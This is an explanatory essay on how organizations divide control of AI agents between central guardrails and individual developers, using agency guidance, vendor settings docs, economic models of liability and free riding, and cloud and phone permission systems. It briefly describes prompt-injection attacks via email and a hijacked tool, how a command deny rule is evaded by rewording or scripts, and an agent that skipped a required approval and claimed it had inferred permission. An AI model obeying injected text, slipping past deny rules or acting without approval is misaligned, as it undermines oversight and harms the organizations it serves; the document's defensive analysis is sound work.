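# Centralized guardrails versus per-developer responsibility in AI deployment

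## Who can set limits on an AI agent at work

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it act, such as a command line, an email account, a database or a browser. Given a goal, an agent works out the steps and carries them out, whereas a chatbot writes an answer and leaves any action to the reader. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes agents in *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* (2025) as directing their own processes and use of tools with little human input.

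An organization that gives AI agents to its staff must decide which restrictions to enforce on everyone and which choices to leave to the people doing the work. A guardrail is any technical restriction or check on what an AI system may say or do, whoever sets it. A central limit is a restriction that an organization or platform enforces on everyone and that no team or user can lift. Local responsibility means that each team, developer or user chooses the safety settings and is accountable for the result. Most workplaces mix the two, often within a single program, so saying that a company "centralizes" or "trusts its developers" means little without specifying which decision is involved.

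### A company of 200 teams

In an imaginary company of 200 teams, AI agents can read staff email, edit the company's code, query the customer database and change cloud resources (the rented servers and storage that its products run on). Most of the teams build ordinary software, but the privacy team erases customers' records when customers ask, and the research team creates test databases in the morning and deletes them at night.

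Anthropic's engineers write that they now routinely give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which they would have refused outright a year earlier. Government agencies are more cautious. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six cyber security agencies from five countries advise organizations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. The imaginary company has already gone beyond that limit.

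An agent with these powers can do harm by mistake. If told to free up storage, it may delete something a customer needs. An outsider can also make it do harm through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material the agent reads to divert it from its user's task. The six agencies give the example of a phishing email whose text gets an inbox-monitoring agent to download malware. In the company of 200 teams, the agent that reads the email may also have the credentials for the cloud account.

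The standard precaution is least privilege, the principle that a person or program gets only the access its task needs. The agencies use a hypothetical procurement agent to show what can happen when a company neglects this principle. To reduce friction, the company gives the agent wide access to financial systems, email and contracts, and checks those permissions only once, at the start. An attacker then takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow, gains all the agent's permissions, and uses them to alter contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate because they attribute these actions to a trusted agent.

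### The five parties

According to Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents*, an agent's behavior depends on four layers: the model, the program around it, the tools, and the environment it runs in. No single party controls all four, and a poor setup in any of the last three can expose even a well-trained model to exploitation.

The model provider, which trains the language model, is furthest from the work. It knows the model's behavior and weaknesses better than anyone, and it can train rules into the model. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a fairly small set of hard rules that neither users nor developers can override, and a larger set of defaults, which apply unless a user or developer changes them. But OpenAI has never seen the imaginary company's database, and a rule written for all users cannot name the tables that hold that company's live customer records.

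OpenAI uses "developers" to mean firms that build products on the model. From here on, "developer" means an employee who writes software with an agent's help, unless the text names a firm.

The maker of the agent program can also set limits. This program, which engineers call the harness, feeds text to the model, runs the commands the model proposes and asks the user for permission. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) rightly treats the harness as a layer of governance as well as of engineering. The maker determines which kinds of rule can exist, because an employer's rule binds only where software applies it. Microsoft's *Manage AI settings in enterprise environments* gives an example. Microsoft's code editor, VS Code, can run several agent programs, including Copilot, Claude and Codex. If an employer imposes central settings on Copilot, VS Code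 by default disables the Claude and Codex programs because they cannot enforce those settings. An administrator can re-enable them, but their sessions then run without Copilot's managed controls on permissions and tools.

The employer still has a lot of power. It issues the accounts, owns the network and can impose managed settings, which override the user's own. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, administrators can lock down tools, restrict MCP servers and turn on a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, programs and network addresses a program can reach. MCP servers are programs that offer tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard, and the imaginary company's agents would probably reach the customer database through one. The security office knows the company's legal duties and hears about trouble in all 200 teams, but it has little idea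 which of the research team's databases are disposable.

The research team does know, and it can act on that knowledge through a settings file that Anthropic provides for each project, which the team stores with its code and shares among its members. Each user also has a personal settings file and answers the agent's requests for permission. Only the user knows what they asked the agent to do and why. Neither the team nor the user can easily see how their choices affect the other 199 teams.

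### One rule in four forms

Suppose the company wants a rule against ever deleting production data, the live data that customers depend on, as opposed to copies for testing. The rule can take four forms, which require very different things from people and machines.

One way to set a limit on an agent is to write it down. Employees can read it in a staff policy, and the agent can read it too if it is in a rules file, a text file in the code repository that tells the agent in ordinary language what to do and avoid. Claude Code's rules file is called CLAUDE.md, and Anthropic describes its contents as "context, not enforced configuration". Anthropic recommends keeping the file under 200 lines, because the model follows longer files less well, and warns that Claude may pick arbitrarily between conflicting instructions. A written limit works only if the model reads it, recognizes that the command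 it is about to issue falls under it, and complies, every time. This is still true when the limit is written centrally. An administrator can install a rules file on every machine in the company, but Anthropic recommends using it only for guidance and using settings for enforcement. One advantage of a written limit is that a capable model can apply it to a method of deletion that nobody thought to list.

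If the rule is a default, teams can change it. Every agent's database account starts as read-only, and a team that needs to delete data can turn deletion on. Keeping the default requires no action, but anyone who changes it should understand the consequences. Microsoft's VS Code lets administrators choose the permission level at which new agent sessions start, and developers can then switch to any other level the organization allows. In the imaginary company, the privacy team would change its setting on the first morning, but a team that was merely in a hurry could do the same.

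A permission prompt is a request for a person to allow or refuse one action just before it runs. In an example from Anthropic, the prompt shows the command, a short description ("Run the test suite") and four possible answers: yes; yes, without asking again for commands that begin the same way; yes, with a switch to a mode in which a model reviews actions instead of the user; and no. The program has to recognize which actions need a prompt and hold them back. The person has to understand the command, know whether the database it names is live, and still be paying attention after dozens of prompts. Losing attention this way is called approval fatigue. The second answer turns approval of one command into an allow rule, a standing setting that lets a type of action run without asking. For shell commands, Claude Code saves that rule and applies it to later sessions in the same repository.

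Users also cannot always count on a permission prompt to appear. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. In their tests, the Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, even though it was set to "Needs approval". When they asked about this, it replied that it had inferred permission from their request.

The last form is a block that no user can lift. In Claude Code, an administrator can create one by adding a deny rule, which always blocks a type of action, to the managed settings. The program enforces the rule regardless of the model's reasoning or the user's instructions, so the developer has nothing to decide. But the administrator has to translate "production data" into something a program can match, which is hard because a deny rule on shell commands works on the text of the command. Anthropic notes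 that a rule against commands beginning with "git push", which sends code to a shared repository, does not stop the same operation written as "git -C . push", and warns that such a rule "isn't a security boundary around the program". An agent that cannot run the usual delete command might still reach the same table through a short script.

Database permissions are a stronger block. If the agent's account has no permission to delete, the deletion fails however the command is worded. This applies the principle of least privilege, and it stops the privacy team as well as everyone else until someone with authority over the database makes an exception.

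All four forms share this difficulty. A written instruction can leave "production" vague for the model to interpret, and a prompt leaves the interpretation to the user. A block requires someone to define "production" beforehand for every database in the company, but the people who can impose the block seldom know what each database is for.

### Deciding, enforcing and answering

Arguments about central control often conflate who decides a rule, what enforces it and who answers for the harm when it fails. These are separate questions, and a central rule can be enforced less strictly than a local one. A security office that puts a rule in a company-wide rules file relies on the model to comply with it. A developer who adds a deny rule to a personal settings file gets hard enforcement, and in Claude Code that rule overrides even a permission granted in the team's project settings.

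Michael and Roesner make a similar distinction in their survey of 21 proposed permission systems for agents. They separate how a user specifies a policy from how the system enforces it. Between the two is a step they call derivation, in which the system turns the user's input into its internal rules. In some of the proposals, an AI model predicts the policy from the user's request and the user never states a rule, so it is hard to say that the user decided anything. An agent could also be left to decide when an action needs human approval, but the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want system designers or operators to make that decision rather than delegate it to the agent.

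Legal liability may depend little on who configured an agent. The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026), from the industry body Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), describes a case in which a Canadian court ordered an airline to pay $812.02 after its chatbot made a customer a promise that contradicted the airline's bereavement policy. Such a ruling settles the company's liability to outsiders but not who is responsible inside the company, which could be the developer who pressed "yes", the team that loosened the default, or the office that never imposed a block. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Agent Shared Security and Safety Responsibility Model (Agent 3SRM)* (2026) introduces an "Agent Owner", who bears final accountability for everything an agent does and cannot delegate it. A company that adopts the term still has to choose the owner. If it chooses the team but lets only the security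 office change the settings, the team will be accountable for limits it had no power to set.

### Shared responsibility in the cloud

The best-known formal division of such duties comes from cloud computing. Under AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model*, Amazon's cloud business is responsible for security "of" the cloud, which covers the buildings, hardware and software that run its services, and the customer is responsible for security "in" the cloud. The boundary depends on the service. A customer who rents a virtual server must update its operating system, configure its firewall and manage its applications, while one who rents only storage leaves the operating system to AWS but must still classify the data, choose the encryption and grant the right permissions. Some tasks, such as patching, fall to both, with AWS patching its infrastructure and customers patching their own systems.

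The scheme works only if both sides agree on who is responsible for what. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025) warns cloud customers that duties often overlap, and that gaps arise when provider and customer each assume the other is handling a task.

AI involves more parties, which creates more opportunities for that mistake. CoSAI's response is that each activity should have exactly one accountable party. In its example, a prompt injection gets past a customer-facing chatbot's guardrails and exposes personal data, and four parties are accountable for different controls. The model provider is accountable for the model's susceptibility and for documenting known weaknesses, and the cloud platform for the isolation that should contain the damage. The firm that built the application is accountable for checking inputs and keeping the chatbot away from personal data, and the organization that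 deployed it for classifying the data and responding to the incident. This principle is harder to apply when agents use tools, because CoSAI gives the agent platform primary responsibility for the safety controls and the application's builder a supporting responsibility for them.

AWS's model has a more basic limitation for the company of 200 teams. It divides responsibility only between AWS and the customer, so it doesn't cover how the company should divide its share among a security office, 200 teams and several thousand users.

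### The case for each arrangement

People who favor central limits argue that all 200 teams can reach the same customer database, so an attacker can get in through the most careless team, however careful the others are. Few teams will include someone who knows that a deny rule misses a reworded command, but a central office needs to learn this only once and can then protect everyone. A strange email that turns up once in each of ten teams looks like noise to each team, while a central office that reads all ten reports can recognize a campaign. For reasons like these, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend a centralized policy decision point that checks identity and authorization for each request while the agent runs.

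Michael and Roesner illustrate the case against central limits. A rule that lets an agent send passport details only to recognized airlines blocks a traveler who books through a specialist agency, and it still allows sharing for a traveler who never wants the details sent. The right permission depends on the person and the context, and a central office serving 200 teams knows little of either. A ban on deletion would stop the privacy team from doing its job and would protect research databases that nobody wants to keep. Teams that need exceptions would then have to wait for people who understand their work less well than they do. A team that has to restore a deleted database itself also has good reason to think hard about what its agent may delete, while a team that relies on someone else's block may stop thinking about it.

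## What economic theory predicts

The arguments for central limits and for local choice are much older than AI agents, and economists have studied versions of them in work on accident law, shared defenses and local government. Their models show which facts the right choice for the company of 200 teams depends on, but not what that choice is.

### Rules before the harm, or payment after it

A state can reduce accidents by ordering people to take precautions, or by letting them choose their own precautions and making them pay for the harm they cause. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, argues that the choice depends on whether the authority or the private party knows more about the risk, whether the party could pay for the harm in full, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to administer. Safety regulation is a reasonable proxy for centralized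 guardrails, and liability for per-developer responsibility.

A companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983), gives the mathematics. In the model, a party spends x on care, the probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises, and an accident does harm h. Society does best when each party chooses the x that minimizes x + p(x)h, so the more harm a party could do, the more it should spend on care.

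Under liability, a party pays only if someone sues, which happens with probability q, and it can never lose more than its assets, y. It therefore minimizes x + p(x) · q · min(h, y), where x is its spending on care, p(x) is the probability of harm given that spending, and h is the size of the harm. If q is below 1 or y is below h, it takes too little care. Regulation avoids this problem, but the authority knows only the average harm, not each party's own, so it sets one standard for all at the level that suits the average party. Safer parties then have to take too much care, and riskier ones may take too little.

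In Shavell's numerical example, the possible harm is spread evenly between $10,000 and $100,000, and the best single standard requires parties to spend $86.12 on care. Liability works better than that standard when parties have $80,000 in assets and a 90% chance of being sued, and also when they have $70,000 and a 65% chance. The standard works better when they have $60,000 and a 50% chance.

An employee stands to lose far less than any of these parties. The example assumes an accident probability of e^(−x/10), where x is the number of dollars spent on care, so the risk a party accepts is inversely proportional to the sum it stands to lose. Someone who would bear all of a $55,000 loss spends about $86 on care and accepts an accident probability of 0.018%. An employee who expects to bear 1% of the same loss spends about $40 and accepts a probability of 1.8%, which is a hundred times higher.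 Other curves of this kind would give different numbers, but people with little to lose would still take less care.

Of the four determinants, knowledge is divided most evenly between the company and its staff. The developer knows whether a database is live, while the security office is more likely to know how often hidden instructions in an email succeed against the model. Shavell extends the model to this situation by treating harm as the sum of two components, one known only to the party and the other common to all parties but known only to the regulator. If parties underestimate the common component, liability leaves them even less careful, and the case for regulation is stronger. If they overestimate it, liability alone may make them careful enough. The extension assumes that the regulator cannot simply tell parties what it knows, because the information is too technical or complex.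 A security office can at least try to tell developers what it knows, though the 200 teams may not read what it sends.

A lawsuit has no exact counterpart when an agent deletes the company's own data, since there is no outside victim. The relevant probability is then the chance that someone traces the loss to the person who approved the command. That chance may be low, as in the six agencies' procurement example, where the logs pointed to a trusted agent. Leaked data may also surface months later, much like the health and environmental harms that Shavell cites as too slow or too dispersed to attribute to anyone.

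Shavell argues that liability is cheaper to administer than regulation because it costs nothing until harm occurs, whereas a regulator has to check compliance all the time. This advantage is probably smaller for AI agents, because software can check a command against a rule for almost nothing. Most of the expense lies in writing the rule and handling requests for exceptions.

Shavell's main conclusion is that using both methods together is usually better than using either alone. Liability induces the riskier parties to do more than the standard requires, so the authority can set a lower standard and spare the safer parties some needless expense. When parties have $80,000 in assets and face a 90% chance of suit, the best standard drops from $86.12 to $70. When they have $60,000 and face a 50% chance, it stays at $86.12 and liability adds nothing. For the employee with 1% of the loss at stake,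 liability is far too weak to lower the best standard. If the model is even roughly right, telling such employees that they are responsible gives the company no reason to relax its central limits.

The obvious compromise, in which the company tells developers that nobody will blame them if they keep to the approved settings, has another problem. It gives developers who keep to the settings no reason to run three agents rather than thirty. Lawyers call this a negligence rule: people pay only for harm that results from taking less than due care. Shavell (2008) shows in *Liability for Accidents* that such a rule can lead people to take the right amount of care each time they do something risky but still do it too often, because they don't pay for the accidents that happen despite due care.

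### Who answers for an agent's mistake

The 1% figure was an assumption, and the law might put more of the loss on the employee. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group that clarifies how English law applies to new technologies, published a statement on liability for harm caused by AI. According to *AI and liability* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the taskforce concludes that an AI system is not a legal person and so cannot itself be liable. Nobody can be vicariously liable for it either, because vicarious liability means answering for another person's wrong, as an employer does for an employee's. An employer can, however, be vicariously liable for an employee's negligent misuse of AI.

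Some duties are stricter and can't be passed to someone else, such as an employer's duty to provide a safe system of work or a hospital's duty to treat its patients safely. If an AI system causes the harm that such a duty exists to prevent, the taskforce thinks the employer or hospital is likely to be liable even if it was not negligent in allowing the use of AI. The statement doesn't bind the courts, though Mishcon de Reya expects judges to consider it.

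The employee can still be liable. Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong*, another law firm's account of the statement, notes that a careless user of AI is likely to be liable for foreseeable harm. But a victim who has lost $500,000 has little reason to pursue a developer who cannot pay when the employer can. Shavell treats vicarious liability as a remedy for this problem. The law puts the cost on a party that has money and some control over the person who caused the harm, and relies on that party to use its control. So the company has a strong legal incentive to prevent accidents, but its developers have a weak one unless the company strengthens it.

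American litigation also shows liability falling on companies, sometimes on a company other than the employer. Derek Mobley applied for more than one hundred jobs through the software firm Workday's screening platform and got none of them. He sued Workday rather than the employers, arguing that it had acted as their legal agent (Chang 2026, *Algorithm as Agent*). The court allowed the discrimination claims to proceed on that theory. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II* treats this step as significant because it suggests that a vendor may be liable as well as the firm that uses its product.

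Kolt (2026) doubts that the threat of consequences could work on the AI agent instead. The usual ways of keeping a human agent loyal are incentives, monitoring and enforcement, which Kolt argues may fail with AI agents that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale.

The remaining incentive is discipline inside the company. A developer may well fear losing a job more than a lawsuit, and in Shavell's terms the job is part of what the developer has at stake. This is the best reply to the claim that local responsibility has no force, but its strength depends on whether the company can tell a careless approval from an unlucky one. If every developer approves dozens of permission prompts a day with little scrutiny and one approval happens to delete a live table, dismissing that developer punishes bad luck more than carelessness, and the others may not become more careful.

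### Walls, links and free riders

In Shavell's model, each party causes its own accidents. Teams that share a system also rely on one another's precautions, so how much each team does depends on how their efforts combine. Varian (2004), in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, illustrates three possibilities with a city's defenses. Under total effort, the wall's strength depends on the sum of the builders' work. Under weakest link, the wall is only as good as its lowest point. Under best shot, the city has several walls and only the highest one matters.

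In the model, each participant gets a benefit v if the system holds, and each unit of effort has a cost c. Under total effort, each participant wants a certain amount of work done and stops contributing once others have done it. The participant with the highest ratio of benefit to cost therefore does all the work, and the rest free-ride. The total is also too low, because the one who works ignores what the others gain. The outcome is the same under best shot. Under weakest link, nobody gains from exceeding the lowest effort in the group, so everyone matches the effort of the participant with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost.

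Group size also affects reliability. Suppose that participants value the system equally but differ in how hard they find effort. Varian shows that a total-effort system then becomes more reliable as participants join, because the group is more likely to include someone who finds effort easy. A weakest-link system becomes less reliable, because the group is more likely to include someone who finds effort hard, as a group of two hundred teams probably would.

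A shared credential, such as one database password that every team's agent uses, is a clear weakest link. A thief needs only one copy, so the security of the customer data depends on the team with the least reason to protect the password. In the imaginary company, that could be the research team, which would be little affected by the loss of the customer database.

A shared database is harder to classify, because protecting it involves several jobs. If every agent's account can delete records, preventing deletion is a weakest-link problem. Recovery is closer to best shot, because one good backup restores the data whoever lost it, and 199 mediocre backups add nothing. Checking the logs for odd queries is more like total effort, since each extra hour helps a little. A company that "centralizes database security" could be centralizing any of these jobs, for different reasons. The center should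 handle backups itself because one competent office is enough, but to prevent deletion it has to make sure that every team meets a minimum standard.

None of the three cases applies to an isolated project. A team that works in its own sandbox on its own test data gets the full benefit of being careful and bears all the losses if it isn't. It has no one to free-ride on, so the level of care it chooses for itself is also the best one for the company.

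Varian also considers penalties to correct the outcome. Under total effort, the participant whose effort costs least should be charged for everyone's losses. This fails in a weakest-link system if the payment goes to the other participants, because those who expect full compensation stop taking care, and the system needs care from all of them. A standard of due care, with liability for anyone who falls below it, does work. A published standard also gives people a better level of effort to aim for, which helps because weakest-link systems can settle at many levels, including poor ones where everyone does little because everyone else does little. A central limit goes further, since a team cannot choose to fall below it.

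The argument for centralized guardrails depends on teams having different costs and benefits. In Varian's weakest-link model, teams with the same costs and benefits would choose the socially best level of effort without intervention. But differences between teams are also the main reason to object to a uniform rule.

### The formal case for local choice

Wallace Oates formalized that objection in *Fiscal Federalism* (1972), a book about which level of government should provide public services. His decentralization theorem, as stated in *A Decentralization Theorem of Taxation* (Lipatov and Weichenrieder, 2016), holds that local provision is always at least as good as central provision when there are no spillover effects or economies of scale. If a central government gives every town the same amount of street lighting, a town that likes that amount could have chosen it for itself, and a town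 that wants more or less could do better by choosing its own. Local choice is therefore better for at least some towns whenever they want different amounts.

The decentralization theorem favors local decisions when there are no spillovers, which are effects on people outside the locality, and no economies of scale, which are savings from doing something once for everybody. The isolated project meets both conditions reasonably well, so the theorem favors letting that team set its own limits. Permission to delete from the shared customer database fails the first condition, because one team's choice endangers the other 199 teams. Finding the gaps in a deny rule fails the second, because one office can do it for everyone.

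When a condition fails, local choice may still be better than central control, but it is no longer guaranteed to be. *Optimal fiscal federalism* describes the choice as a balance between the inefficiency of central uniformity and that of local spillovers, either of which can be larger. Koethenbuerger (2008), in *Revisiting the "Decentralization Theorem"*, finds that greater spillovers can reduce the advantage of central control.

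When the theorem is applied to a company, its weakest part is the assumption that the center must treat everyone alike. Shavell's model makes a similar assumption because the regulator cannot observe each party's circumstances. But a company's security office can ask the privacy team what it does and write a separate rule for it. Doing this for 200 teams is slow, and teams have some reason to exaggerate their needs, but it is possible. An intermediate level may also help. *On the Optimal Allocation of Responsibilities* suggests that middle tiers of government can balance local responsiveness with economies of scale. In a company, the middle tier could be a division in which 20 teams handle the same kind of data.

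### The arithmetic of 200 teams

Even if a central office makes mistakes as often as a team does, the two arrangements fail differently. Suppose that each of 200 teams has a 2% chance in any year of choosing a setting that lets its agent delete live data, and that the teams err independently. The chance that all 200 get it right is 0.98^200, or about 1.8%, so the chance of at least one failure is about 98%. The expected number of failures is 200 × 0.02 = 4.

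Suppose the 200 choices are replaced with one shared rule that has the same 2% probability of being wrong. In 98 years out of 100, nothing happens. In the other two, the rule fails for all 200 teams. The expected number of failures is still 4 (0.02 × 200), but they happen together. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, in which one fault disables many systems at once because they share a component or rule. In the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, for example, one faulty update to a security program crashed computers around the world.

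With both layers in place, a team loses data only if the shared rule and its own setting both fail. If the two fail independently, the probability of this is 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004 per team, and the expected number of failures falls to 0.08.

| Arrangement | Expected failures per year | Chance of at least one | Average of (failures)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 separate choices | 4 | 98% | 20 |
| One shared rule | 4 | 2% | 800 |
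| Both, if independent | 0.08 | just under 2% | 0.4 |

The company should be indifferent between the first two rows if each failure does the same harm, but the shared rule is worse if harm grows faster than the number of failures. This could happen because four teams that lose their data can borrow staff and systems from the other 196, whereas if all 200 lose it on the same morning, there is nobody to borrow from. The last column assumes that harm rises with the square of the number of failures, in which case the shared rule does 40 times as much expected damage. For the expected damage to be equal, the central office would have to be wrong only about once in 2,000 years instead of once in 50.

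If the first failure does all the damage, the comparison reverses. For example, when the teams share one customer database, the first agent to delete it causes the entire loss. Only the third column matters in that case, and the shared rule is about 49 times safer than 200 separate choices. Arguments about the risk of central failure therefore need to specify whether the teams have separate things to lose or share one, because the same 2% can support either arrangement.

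The figures for separate choices also assume that the teams choose independently. If most teams accept the same default, or copy a settings file from the same colleague, they will tend to be wrong at the same time, so leaving every decision to the teams does not rule out a common-mode failure. A correlation of only 0.1 between the teams' errors raises the average squared number of failures from about 20 to about 98.

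Independence matters even more for the third row, because the fall from 4 to 0.08 depends entirely on it. If half of the teams' own settings are also wrong whenever the shared rule is wrong, the expected number of failures is 200 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 2. That could easily happen if the central office and the teams rely on the same mistaken list of live databases. People can also undo the independence by reacting to the other layer. *Redundancy and Reliability* (Cheng, 2005) shows that a system with more redundancy can be less reliable, because people may make less effort when they know that someone else is checking. If developers trust the central rule and their own error rate rises from 2% to 20%, the expected number of failures with both layers is 0.8. That is ten times 0.08, but still a fifth of what either layer gives alone at the original rate.

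### What the models leave out

This analysis holds the 2% fixed, but real teams and offices learn. Local governments, for example, can try different policies and copy the ones that work. *An Essay on Fiscal Federalism* (Oates) lists this idea, known as "laboratory federalism", among the active topics in research on local government. Two hundred separate choices would give the company about four failures a year to learn from and a variety of settings to compare. One shared rule would usually produce no failures in a given year, so a flaw could go unnoticed for decades. Once the company finds the flaw, though, it can fix it for everyone in an afternoon.

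The models also assume compliance. In Shavell's model, parties must meet the standard before they can act at all, but a developer who finds a rule intolerable may switch to a tool the company doesn't control, where neither layer applies.

The most serious omission from the arithmetic is the loss from stopping work that should have gone ahead. Fear of blame can stop such work, just as a block can. A developer who gets little of the credit when an agent saves the company a month of work, but all the blame for an accident, has reason to use the agent less than the company would like. Schwartzstein and Shleifer study a similar problem among firms whose innovations benefit society more than they benefit the firm. They conclude that complying with a safety standard should sometimes reduce a firm's liability and sometimes remove it altogether. This conflicts with Shavell's case for joint use, in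 which a party that meets the standard still pays for the harm it does. A company has reason to follow Shavell if it fears reckless use of agents, but to promise developers protection when they keep within the limits if it fears they are too timid.

For blocks, a rough calculation shows how much the omission can matter. Suppose that each team makes 1,000 legitimate deletions a year, and that adding the shared rule wrongly blocks 1% of them and wastes half an hour each time. Across all the teams, that is 2,000 interruptions and 1,000 lost hours. If the layers are independent, the rule cuts the expected number of failures from 4 to 0.08, so it is worthwhile only if the average failure does damage equivalent to more than about 255 hours of work. Losing the live customer database would do far more damage than that, but losing one of the research team's test databases, which the team was going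 to delete that night anyway, would do almost no damage.

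## How limits are enforced in clouds, phones and coding agents

The calculations for the company of 200 teams assumed that a rule holds once a security office writes it. Whether it holds depends on where the check happens. A cloud provider checks each request on its own servers, and a phone checks an app's requests in the operating system, underneath the app. Most coding agents check central rules inside the agent program, often on a laptop the developer controls.

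### Ceilings in the cloud

Large companies usually split their work on AWS into many accounts, often one or more per team. Each account has an administrator, who decides what the people and programs in it may do. The company can arrange its accounts in a tree, grouping them into organizational units under a single root. A service control policy (SCP) lists allowed or forbidden actions. The company attaches it to a point in the tree, and it applies to every account below that point.

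AWS's *Service control policies (SCPs)* explains that an SCP limits what an account's administrator can grant but doesn't grant any permissions itself. An employee who has no permissions from the administrator can do nothing, even if every SCP allows everything. If an SCP forbids an action, it is blocked even for an employee with the AdministratorAccess policy, which covers every action, and for the root user, the account's most powerful login.

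Let O be the set of actions that the SCPs allow, P the set that the account's own policies allow, and D the set that any of these policies explicitly denies. What a person or program can actually do is

(O ∩ P) − D

which means every action that is in both O and P, except those in D. O is itself an intersection. According to AWS's *SCP evaluation*, an action needs an Allow statement at the root, at each organizational unit on the way down, and at the account. D is a union, because one denial at any level is enough. P is a union too in the ordinary case. AWS's *Policy evaluation logic* states that within one account a permission can come either from a policy on the user or from one on the resource. Nobody has to work out which rule takes precedence, since a denial always wins.

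Suppose a product team's agent asks AWS to delete the server that hosts the customer database. The company has left AWS's default policy, FullAWSAccess, at all three levels of the tree, and has attached a second SCP denying this action to the production unit. AWS authenticates the agent's credential and gathers the policies that apply to it. The action is in O because FullAWSAccess allows it at every level, and in P because the team made its agent an administrator. But it is also in D, so AWS refuses the request. The table compares this request with three others, each aimed at a database in the sender's own account.

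| Sender | In O? | In P? | In D? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product team's agent, an administrator | Yes | Yes | Yes | Refused |
| Research team's agent, an administrator | Yes | Yes | No | Deleted |
| Research team's agent, read-only | Yes | No | No | Refused |
| Administrator in the management account | SCPs don't apply | Yes | No | Deleted |

The research team never had to ask the security office for permission, and the product team could not have overruled that office. The privacy team can still delete customers' records, because SQL delete commands go to the database, not to AWS. For the same reason, this SCP would not stop an agent with a database password from emptying every table.

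The largest documented exception, shown in the last row of the table, is the management account, from which the company runs the whole tree. SCPs have no effect on that account, so they don't limit an agent with credentials there. They also don't restrict service-linked roles, which AWS's own services use to act on a customer's behalf. If a team opens a storage folder to someone at another company, the team's SCPs don't apply to that person. AWS lists a few odder exemptions, such as setting reverse DNS for certain email servers as the root user, and tasks on the Mechanical Turk service.

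A central mistake in this system affects everyone at once. If the company removes FullAWSAccess without replacing it, every action in every account below the management account fails. Switching the SCP feature off detaches all the company's SCPs, and switching it back on restores only FullAWSAccess. AWS therefore advises customers to try a new SCP on one account or a few at a time before attaching it to the root. AWS also shows administrators which permitted services each account has used and when, so a security office can withdraw unused access without first asking 200 teams what they need. This reduces the knowledge disadvantage that economic theory assigns to the center.

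### Three layers on a phone

On a phone, the operating system, the app store and the user each limit what apps can do. The operating system isolates apps from one another. Android gives each app its own user identity in the Linux kernel, so one app can't read another's private files. On an ordinary phone, neither the developer nor the user can switch this off. The app store sets rules for developers. Since 2019, for example, Google Play has barred most apps from reading text messages and call logs unless the user has chosen the app as the default for messages or calls. The user answers prompts about whether an app can use things like location, the camera and the microphone.

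A store reviewer can judge whether a flashlight app has a good reason to request the phone's location, which isolation can't do. But the reviewer can only judge this for the app in general, not for a particular user at a particular time. The store's rules also apply only to apps distributed through the store, while isolation and permission prompts apply to Android apps from any source.

Until 2015, Android showed users a list of permissions before installing an app, and they had to accept the whole list or go without the app. In October of that year, Google released Android 6.0, which moved the request to the moment when the running app needs the access. Users could now refuse one permission and keep the app, or withdraw a permission later. They had already controlled whether to grant access, but they now made several small decisions while using the app instead of one large decision before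 installing it. Developers could no longer make installation conditional on accepting every permission, but they gained a say in when to ask. Google still decided which permissions needed a prompt, and did not require one for internet access.

The change also depended on Google Play's rules. An app built for an older version of Android could still request all its permissions at installation, though users could revoke them afterwards. In 2018 Google Play began requiring new apps and updates to target a recent version of Android, so they could no longer do this.

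Later versions of Android gave users more ways to respond to permission requests. Android 10 (2019) let them share their location only while using an app, Android 11 (2020) let them grant some permissions just once, and Android 14 (2023) let them share selected photos instead of the whole library. Android 11 also stops showing a request after the user refuses it twice, and withdraws permissions from apps the user has not opened for months.

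Employers form a fourth layer on phones they manage, because an administrator can set permissions for work apps in advance. Since Android 12, an employer can deny a work app access to the camera, microphone or location on an employee's own phone, but can't grant it. The app therefore gets access only if the employee grants it and the employer hasn't denied it, which is another case of the intersection rule.

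Google is also extending its central control to apps installed from outside its store. In August 2025 it announced that certified Android phones would install only apps from developers with a verified identity, starting in four countries in September 2026. It later promised experienced users a way to install other apps.

### Managed settings in coding agents

Microsoft warns administrators that AI features in VS Code can act with all of the user's permissions. A coding agent therefore lacks the kind of isolation Android provides unless somebody adds a sandbox. Employers rely heavily on managed settings instead, and GitHub built most of Copilot's managed settings during the summer of 2026.

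GitHub's *Deploy managed Copilot settings via MDM in VS Code and CLI* (2026) describes three ways to deliver the policy to a laptop. Mobile device management (MDM), the software IT departments use to administer laptops and phones, can write it into the operating system's protected preferences. GitHub's server can send it to anyone who signs in with a company account. An administrator can also place a file in a system folder that ordinary users can't change. For most settings, if these sources conflict, MDM overrides the server and the server overrides the file.

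Claude Code ranks the server first and MDM second among its sources of settings. According to Anthropic's *Managed settings*, by default it takes most settings only from the highest-ranked source that contains any policy. Suppose a company's IT team has installed a list of denied commands on every laptop, and a colleague then uses Anthropic's web console to set a default model for all staff. Claude Code now takes its settings from the console and stops applying the laptops' deny list. It displays no warning, although its status command names the source it skipped. An administrator can avoid this by configuring Claude Code to merge its sources.

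Copilot always combines permission rules, much as AWS does. In GitHub's *Enterprise managed settings*, a rule can deny an operation, require fresh approval for it, or allow it without a prompt. When rules conflict, the strictest applies, so a denial from any source blocks the operation. An operation is allowed without a prompt only if it is on every allow list. For example, if the MDM policy allows "npm test" and "git commit" but the server policy allows only "npm test", the agent still has to ask before it commits. Once a company has defined any permission rule, Copilot also asks about operations that match no rule.

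GitHub's documentation shows that the company is still working out how much control to delegate. In July 2026, GitHub's *Configuring enterprise-managed settings* described an enterprise-wide policy that individual organizations within the enterprise could not override. On August 3, GitHub's *Enterprise team specialization for managed settings* (2026) announced that administrators could let particular teams change individual settings. It suggested letting a team of "AI Pioneers" turn off permission prompts. By November, the reference documentation had a stricter rule for that setting, under which no team could turn off prompts if any layer of policy forbade it.

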